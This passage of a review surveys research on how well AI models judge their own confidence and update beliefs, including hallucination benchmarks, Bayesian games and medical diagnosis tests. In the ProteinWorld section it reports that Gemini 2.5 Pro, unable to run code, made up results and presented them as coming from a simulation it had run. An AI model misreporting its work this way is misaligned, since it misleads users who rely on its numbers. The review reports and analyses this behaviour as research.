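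Neither experiment shows that this state is a good guide to the truth. When Kumaran and colleagues raised Gemma's confidence from the lowest setting to the highest, it answered about 60 more questions in every 100. About half of those extra answers were right, compared with 59% of the answers it gave at the lowest setting. They also tried to predict whether each answer would be right from Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, but achieved an AUROC of only 0.59. After accounting for the two measures of confidence, the remaining information about correctness in that activity predicted abstention no better than chance.

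### Following a threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt instructed each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted which questions each model would decline. For GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold affected abstention about equally.

GPT-4o was far more cautious than the instruction required. According to the formula that the researchers fitted to its choices, at 80% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. The formula also implies that at a threshold of 10%, it needed about 60% confidence before it became more likely to answer than to abstain. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a 10% threshold amounts to an instruction to answer everything. DeepSeek came closest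 to following the rule. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 76%.

With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. They also left a Llama model out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time in the second phase. The results therefore describe how models use confidence once a prompt has got them to abstain at all, but they don't show that models do this reliably.

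### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

Developers could try to improve the signal by training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this to find out what models learn from such training. They trained each of ten small open models to predict its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic before answering them. They then tested the models on questions from topics not in the training set.

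For each question, they compared the prediction with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one of them has all the probability. Three invented cases with four options show how the two can come apart.

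| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last case, the model makes the same mistake almost every time, so it is as consistent as in the first case, where it is almost always right. A predictor that relied on consistency alone would give both answers the same high confidence.

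Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, though the two figures are not fully comparable because the researchers read the trained prediction from an output added to the network instead of asking for a number. On science and medicine, however, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, although the training had rewarded only accuracy.

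One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on medical questions. On new medical topics, its predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It kept choosing the same wrong option on many of these questions, so its accuracy on them was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. It had learned to detect when it was guessing, but not when it was consistently wrong.

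In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to how closely the test problems resembled the training problems. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training set, the closer the predictions were to consistency.

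They describe the two signals as first-person and third-person knowledge. Third-person knowledge is like that of a teacher who has marked many of a pupil's multiplication tests and can predict the next result without knowing how sure the pupil feels. A trained model can likewise learn that it is bad at a certain kind of problem, but what it learns about multiplication doesn't help with ophthalmology. Consistency, the first-person signal, is available for any question, which would explain why the models learned to use it early in training and applied it everywhere.

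Consistency is still a useful signal. If a model is competent in a subject, most of the answers it gives consistently will be right, and a correlation of 0.81 is far better than the stated confidence of the untrained models. But consistency fails on errors that are also hard to detect in other ways. DeepSeek-V3 gave differing dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. If its training text had consistently given the same wrong date, it would have repeated that date each time.

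In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam five times. When they answered the original problems without giving an explanation, only 55% of their answers were right, but they changed their answer to each problem just 0.7 times on average. Even if every change was on a problem that the model got wrong at least once, those problems would average at most about 1.6 changes each. So the models repeated many of their wrong answers.

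Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its own false beliefs, because it can hold them as firmly as true ones. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give a reason for more optimism. A network calculates its token probabilities from its internal state, and the meaning of the answer depends on the tokens. Each step can lose information about uncertainty but can't add any, so the internal state may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. In their example, a very small model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question every time it was sampled, while its internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

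That is only one example, and the larger experiments are less promising. Yax and colleagues trained with access to the whole network and still found no signal of error that carried over to distant subjects. However, their models were small and answered without writing out any steps. A model that can check its work might catch a misconception by deriving a contradiction, which it cannot do when it must choose an option immediately.

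### Hard and easy questions

People also tend to overestimate their chances on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In an experiment described in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants underestimated their chance of passing the first level, which 87% of them passed, then overestimated their chances at the harder levels that followed.

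Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On school science and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

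Those tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and predicts the age at death. It also gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

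The averages don't show the large difference between the five models marketed as reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the six chat models, such as GPT-4o.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
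| Rise in overconfidence for each point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The two groups predicted ages about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was almost entirely in judging how likely their predictions were to be right. In the last row, a score of 0 would mean that confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and a score of 1 would mean that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, with a score of 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and hardly depended on whether the margin was 1 year or 20. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so the difference comes from the models themselves, though not necessarily from their reasoning training.

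The hard-easy effect can arise without human-like psychology. If a system reported 75% confidence on every question, it would be overconfident on a test where it scored 50% and underconfident on one where it scored 95%. Any confidence signal that varies too little with difficulty produces the same pattern. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation for both people and models.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to question difficulty than people's is. They tested no human participants, so the comparison relies on earlier psychological research. The models' confidence also changed when the prompt told them to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. Their accuracy stayed the same, so their stated confidence partly reflected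 a stereotype of the speaker. Asking for the confidence and the answer in separate prompts made the models less overconfident and more sensitive to difficulty.

LifeEval measures a different ability from the one that Yax and colleagues studied. The uncertainty is in how long people live, so a model can calculate the right confidence from general knowledge about mortality, without knowing how reliable it is. The results show that the better models of 2025 could assign sensible probabilities to a familiar kind of uncertain event, but they are weaker evidence that those models could tell which facts they had misremembered.

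The researchers' data cleaning may also have hidden some good behaviour. They dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring such responses. They then kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### Accuracy and restraint in current models

The most useful evidence on today's best models comes from a benchmark that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. At the time, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored slightly above zero.

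Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though the company revised the benchmark in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 on a scale from −100 to 100. It also has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

It does not have the lowest hallucination rate, which the benchmark defines as

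hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator includes only the questions the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the true one. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%.

A hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, but it is easy to misread as the share among all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 out of 100 questions right. Its net score, the number right minus the number wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12 wrong. It partly answers or declines the other 9. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, though a user would see only about 12 false answers per 100 questions. A model with the same rate but an accuracy of 20%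 would give about 46.

Whatever LFM3-1.7B's accuracy is, a rate of 8% means it gives at most about 8 false answers per 100 questions, fewer than the leader gives. For the two Gemini models the limit is about 4. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements could reasonably prefer any of these three to the model that answers the most questions correctly, though they would leave more questions unanswered.

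Most of the improvement at the top of the leaderboard seems to have come from greater knowledge. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has a hallucination rate of about 57%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, so it is no more likely to decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge. The comparison is rough because the questions Claude Fable 5.2 still gets wrong are probably harder and may include more misconceptions that a model can't distinguish from knowledge.

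A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows. A model that declined questions at random would have a lower rate than one that always answered, but its abstentions would contain no information about what it knows. To find out whether a model is withholding correct or incorrect answers, researchers have to make it answer the questions it declined, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

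## Whether models revise beliefs correctly as evidence arrives

A model could accurately judge how much it knows now and still respond badly to new evidence. It might change its estimate too much or too little, or react to the wording of the evidence instead of the content. Small networks trained from scratch can update almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, but this doesn't show how a general-purpose chatbot treats evidence in a prompt. To find out, researchers compare a model's probabilities before and after each piece of evidence. This comparison only makes sense if the model's numbers follow the rules of probability.

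### Coherent probabilities

Suppose exactly one of two things will happen, and an agent gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If it bets according to these numbers, it should accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first thing happens, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. If it buys both tickets, it spends $1.10. Only one ticket pays out, so it gets back $1.00 and loses 10 cents whichever thing happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the agent's numbers break a basic rule of probability. Here the broken rule is that the two probabilities must sum to 1.

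Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. They took questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark and wrote variants with a fixed logical relation to the originals. The table shows an example of each kind of variant, with the probabilities Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats.

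| Rule | Questions | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation must sum to 100% | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35% and 88% |
| A more demanding claim can't be more probable | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60% and 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event must get the same probability | Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% |

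Almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios when it answered the related questions in separate chats. When the models answered them in one chat, where they could see their earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

The violation rate for separate chats overstates the models' inconsistency. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation, and the models' answers were partly random, so giving 30% to one wording and 31% to another would have counted. The 23-point excess on Taiwan is harder to explain this way. Within one chat, a model that has just answered 35% needs only subtraction to answer 65%, so the good result there shows that the models can apply the rules of probability, but not that they had a stable estimate for Taiwan.

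Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone who gives a fair coin a 99% chance of heads and a 1% chance of tails is coherent but inaccurate. ForecastBench measures accuracy by scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known, so a model could pass every Dutch book test and still score badly on it.

### Comparing models with an exact posterior

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating with two games. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it rated how well each animal on its list of candidates fitted all the answers so far. There are no standard figures for how likely a "yes" is for each animal and question, so the researchers got these likelihoods from the model, one animal and one question at a time. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the model should have believed. For example, if a model thinks "Can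 it swim?" has a 90% chance of a "yes" for an otter and 60% for a cat, a "yes" should multiply the odds of otter over cat by 1.5. Because the likelihoods come from the model, the test measures its consistency rather than its knowledge of animals.

The other game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. The proteins are fictional, so remembering real biology doesn't help. It has five worlds, each with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior probability of each protein and an exact statistical description of what each experiment would show. The model chose an experiment, saw the result and stated a new probability for every protein, repeating this until it had run six experiments.

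A smaller example with four equally likely proteins shows what this involves. An experiment measures a protein's "Helix-Torsion Index" as −1.47. In each kind of protein, the index follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², so the likelihood of a measurement y is

f(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Xylocorein has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, which gives a likelihood of 0.354. Nebulase has a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81, which gives a likelihood of 0.012. The likelihoods for the other two are practically zero. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. With reasoning turned off, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. With reasoning turned on, it wrote out the calculation and answered 0.967.

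The full experiments gave similar results. Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested were far from the correct posterior after only a few pieces of evidence, in both games. In ProteinWorld, the stronger models often identified the most likely hypothesis but gave it the wrong probability, while the weaker ones did little better than guessing.

These errors also led to worse choices of what to ask next. The best question has the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected fall in entropy. If eight animals are equally likely, a question that divides them four and four gains one bit, while one that singles out a single animal gains only 0.54 bits on average. An agent with the wrong probabilities will misjudge these gains and waste questions. The models without reasoning finally gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower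 than an ideal Bayesian player did.

Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and turning it on almost eliminated the errors in ProteinWorld, however many experiments the model had seen. Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal player throughout. The remaining errors usually came from arithmetic mistakes or from a model running out of reasoning tokens before it finished. The models also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens. Reasoning also improved all three models in Twenty Questions, where Gemma's beliefs were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

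### Problems that need a computer

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihood has no exact formula because of how a protein's attributes depend on one another. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which averages the results of many random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for simulation without a hint. Its next step depended on whether it could run code.

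| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When it couldn't run code, the model made up results and wrote as though they came from a simulation it had run. This kind of fluent error is particularly misleading because the model described the method correctly, which might have led a reader who knew some statistics to trust the numbers more. Gemma 4 31B instead recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

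When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it replaced quantities that vary with their averages. As a result, it gave zero probability to two proteins whose true probabilities add up to 42%. This mistake is especially bad because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

With access to Python, the model wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein. All four of its probabilities were within 0.014 of the correct ones.

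The model decided what to average and wrote the program, and the computer did the averaging, so it is debatable whether this success belongs to the model or to the model and computer together. We usually accept that a statistician can reason under uncertainty even if she uses a computer for the same kind of integral. As with the spanning-tree algorithm, nobody had already worked out the answer for the model to look up.

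For someone relying on the answer, however, the whole system matters. The same model gave the same protein a probability of 85% without code and 27% with it. A test of the model with code is little evidence of how far to trust it in an app where it can't use code.

Some researchers have instead moved work from the model to the software around it. The BED-LLM framework plays Twenty Questions by asking the model only how likely a "yes" is for one animal at a time, and does the rest of the updating outside the model. Filbry and colleagues compared this with telling three newer reasoning models to do the whole procedure themselves. The models identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM did, and sometimes more often.

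The more important limitation is that ProteinWorld supplies the prior and all the likelihoods. Someone who hears a strange noise from a car engine is given neither. The results show that recent models can do the calculation once a problem is fully specified. This is a real ability, but it leaves out much of what makes ordinary evidence hard to interpret.

### Evidence that arrives over many turns

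*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave models evidence one conversation turn at a time. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and measured their beliefs by the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. These models are old by current standards, and they answered without reasoning first.

In the simplest task, the models saw 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct forecast of heads is

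(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

so two heads in ten flips should give a forecast of 3/12, or 0.25. All the models tended to move in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

In another task, each model had to infer which of four types of viewer a person was and use that to predict their rating of a film. It read the person's ratings of 50 other films, with the titles removed, along with each type's average rating of each film. Samanta and colleagues compared the model's answers with the correct posterior using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

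| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type of viewer but worse at giving probabilities for the rating. Comparing the models with the exact calculation is slightly unfair, because the models saw only average ratings, while the calculation used the full range of ratings for each type. A model that put nearly all its probability on the average would look far from the correct answer even if it had identified the type of viewer. But an average doesn't justify that much certainty, so this would still be a kind of overconfidence.

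The same weakness appeared when models judged how urgently patients needed care. Another model played the patients, some of whom exaggerated or understated their symptoms. Midway through the conversation, the best models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true way of describing symptoms, but they did not reliably correct for it. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classed 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases as emergencies.

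Samanta and colleagues tested models on 100 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had been in the wrong. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked with the poster than when they only read the facts. The larger models mostly corrected this as more damaging details came out, but the smaller ones tended not to. One possible reason is that a model's own sympathetic replies stay in the conversation and influence its later estimates.

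### Updating in long games

Language models showed a different problem in games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated two-player games, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to find the one person who doesn't know a secret word. In each game, a good player has to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card.

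The researchers asked the models what they believed about these hidden facts, and also estimated the answers from the models' internal activity with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to examples with known answers. The probe's estimate was more accurate than the model's stated belief in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the internal activity.

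Sobotka and colleagues fitted the probe using the correct answers, whereas the models had no such training in reporting their beliefs, so the probe's results don't show that the models withheld answers they knew. But when the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the record of the game, it came close to the internal probe only for the opponent's strategy, which can be inferred almost entirely by counting moves. For facts that take more working out, it did little better than chance. So the networks had done some of the inference but did not fully use it in their answers. Similarly, in Damani and colleagues' experiment, token confidence separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did.

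To measure updating, Sobotka and colleagues used Bayes' theorem in its logarithmic form:

log [P(H | E) / P(not H | E)] = log [P(H) / P(not H)] + log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last term is how far the evidence should move the log-odds. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type plays it 40% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double, whether in round 2 or round 20.

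In the early rounds of the two-player games, Llama's internal estimates moved by about the right amount, but later they moved too little. Across the games, the correlation between the actual and correct changes also declined. For internal estimates, it fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-player games and by the third turn in the others. The models' stated beliefs started out less coherent than their internal estimates and also got worse.

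The decline may be partly due to memory. The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. The measurement may also exaggerate the decline. After many rounds, the probability of one type of opponent should be close to 100%, where a tiny error in probability is a large error in odds. For example, going from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles the odds.

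This may be consistent with *BayesBench*, where the larger models moved too far. Samanta and colleagues measured how far a forecast was from the correct one, while Sobotka and colleagues measured the size of each new step. A model that becomes nearly certain too early could fail both tests, because it has little room to move when more evidence arrives.

The models also played worse than their information allowed. In the two-player games, Llama 3.1 70B earned 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Choosing the best action for the belief represented in its internal activity would have earned 96% of the improvement it missed. Across the three models, choosing actions this way would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of games.

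Part of that gap may have causes other than a failure to use beliefs. If the payoffs in a game with two actions are independent random numbers, half the time one action pays more whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example game, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's action, while action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A player who chooses A here has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better belief about the opponent wouldn't help. The models also favoured particular action letters. Putting the decoded beliefs in the prompt changed the models' choices but did not consistently increase their payoffs.

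### Acting like a Bayesian and computing like one

A model whose answers match Bayes' theorem may have reached them in some other way. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a task in which an assistant recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which the user preferred. It has to infer the user's fixed preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. An ideal Bayesian assistant gives a probability to every possible combination of preferences, updates the probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

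The experiment compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The first had no extra training, the second had learned to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the third had learned from the users' actual choices. On new cases, the version trained on the ideal assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on actual choices. Agreement for the version with no extra training was close to chance, at one in three.

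The measure favours a model trained to imitate the ideal assistant, but there is also a good reason why training on the correct answers might be worse. In the first round, the model has no evidence of what the user wants. A model trained on the user's actual choices must still produce the right flight, so its training pushes it to guess, whereas the ideal assistant's recommendation depends only on the available evidence. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which models learn to guess because tests reward only right answers.

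Tsvilodub and colleagues set four requirements, each harder to meet than the one before.

| Requirement | Measurement | Trained on ideal assistant | Trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a Bayesian would | Agreement with the ideal assistant | 0.84 (met) | 0.69 (met) |
| Represent the right beliefs | Divergence of the decoded posterior from the correct one | 0.35 (met) | 0.45 (met) |
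| Use those beliefs | Accuracy after the researchers changed the belief; about 0.5 is chance | 0.77 (partly met) | 0.52 (not met) |
| Turn beliefs into choices correctly | Gain from replacing the model's last step with an exact calculation | 0.02 (partly met) | 0.09 (not met) |

Agreement of 69% may not be enough to say that a model acts as a Bayesian would. Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked at whether behaviour changed in the right way. For example, both trained models were about as accurate when the same evidence came in a different order, and less accurate when three of the user's choices were random. Their mistakes differed, though. When the model trained on the ideal assistant was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

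The third requirement is the most informative, because a belief can be present in a network without affecting what it does. The researchers replaced part of the model's internal activity with a pattern from cases where the user had a strong preference, such as one for cheap flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on the ideal assistant usually responded correctly. The one trained on actual choices did little better than chance, although it also had fairly accurate beliefs. Random patterns of the same strength had almost no effect.

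For the last requirement, the researchers calculated the best flight exactly from each model's decoded beliefs. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the ideal assistant, so that model was already using its beliefs about as well as possible. The other model improved from 69% to 78%, so it had useful information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

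Even the better model seemed to depend more on combining all the rounds at once than on updating a posterior after each round, as the textbook procedure does. When the researchers restricted the network so that information could pass only from each round to the next, agreement fell to 56%. When it could only combine all the rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. Since agreement fell under both restrictions, neither method fully describes what the model does.

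How a model gets the right answer matters little for recommending flights. It matters more for predicting what the model will do with an unfamiliar problem, since a shortcut that works for flights may fail elsewhere. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only this task, so they can't say how far the training carries over to others.

### Court cases and diagnoses

Real evidence rarely comes with stated likelihoods. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In one case, Ann Griffiths accused George Gowens of tearing a banknote from her hand. Asked about her sobriety, she said "I was not drunk", but also that she was not too drunk for the Justice to examine her. The second statement clearly weakens the first, but there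 is no formula for how much.

The researchers presented the evidence in each trial over three rounds, starting with either the items that favoured the prosecution or those that favoured the defence. A Bayesian would reach the same final belief either way. The order still had some effect on large models such as GPT-5. For trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers estimated the correct posterior. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with this estimate, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated less.

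A moderate correlation is encouraging for such messy material, but the reference is less reliable than the one in ProteinWorld. It relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strongly each piece of evidence pointed to guilt. Human ratings largely agreed with Gemini's, but there is no independent record of the right likelihoods. Some of the correlation may come from language models judging evidence in similar ways.

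Medical diagnosis at least provides a correct answer at the end. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of medical experts who decide what to ask the patient, then which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the test for this system, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A language model called the Gatekeeper reveals the details of each case only on request. The system or doctor being tested decides when to stop and give a diagnosis.

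EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases in the benchmark. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

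In an earlier comparison, 21 physicians scored 20% and the system scored 85.5%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the new results, references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind, which partly answers the objection. But the physicians again worked alone, and the study did not include the specialist teams that would normally handle cases this hard. The cases were also simulations, so the scores don't show whether patients would do better.

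These results are strong evidence that an AI system can gather information and reach the right conclusion from it. A version designed to save money was right on 81% of the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. It would be hard to save that much without choosing tests with high expected information gain, meaning tests that distinguish between the remaining possibilities. It is again unclear how much the underlying model contributed, because the simulated panel in the 2025 version raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points.

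The scores are weaker evidence about the probabilities a system assigns before it reaches a final diagnosis. A system that gave the right diagnosis a 51% probability gets the same score as one that gave it 99%, and a doctor deciding whether to begin a risky treatment needs to know that probability.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, which can cause inflammation of the heart, explained what was wrong. But the hospital had already treated this patient, so the model interpreted evidence that other people had chosen to collect. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which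 patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and doctors will assess the same patients independently.

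## Whether writing out reasoning makes confidence more accurate

With reasoning turned on, models came close to the correct posterior in ProteinWorld, where the prompt contained every figure they needed. Most questions come without such figures, so it is less obvious how writing out steps affects a model's confidence. The model could use the steps to weigh evidence, by considering other answers, finding mistakes and adjusting. The steps could also be more fluent text that raises the model's confidence as well as the reader's. A page of argument for an answer makes that answer a likely continuation, whether or not the argument is sound.

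If a model weighs evidence in its written reasoning, its confidence should fall when the reasoning goes wrong and should become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the reasoning only makes the answer seem more convincing, confidence should rise as the text gets longer, by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. A rise in average confidence doesn't show which is happening, because accuracy usually rises too.

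### Confidence that improves as the text unfolds

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, which covered trivia, mathematics and other academic subjects. It then chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC than its counterpart. (The published figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical on every set, probably because of a copying error. Without one of them, the count is 27 of 30.)

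The trivia results are the most informative, because writing out steps does little to improve accuracy on trivia questions. On one trivia set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% of the questions right and its chat counterpart got 64%. Yet GLM-Z1 had a lower calibration error (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64), so better answers do not explain its more accurate confidence.

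To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut off each reasoning text at every tenth of its length and had the model give its answer and confidence there. In the reasoning models, most measures of how accurate the confidence was improved steadily as the text went on, while in the chat models they showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse. On one question, the model gave the correct answer, the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes, at every point, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him.

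The researchers also removed parts of one model's written reasoning and asked it again for its answer and confidence. The table shows the results on the TriviaQA questions.

| Text before the answer | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 73% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 72% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 73% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
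| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| No reasoning | 70% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

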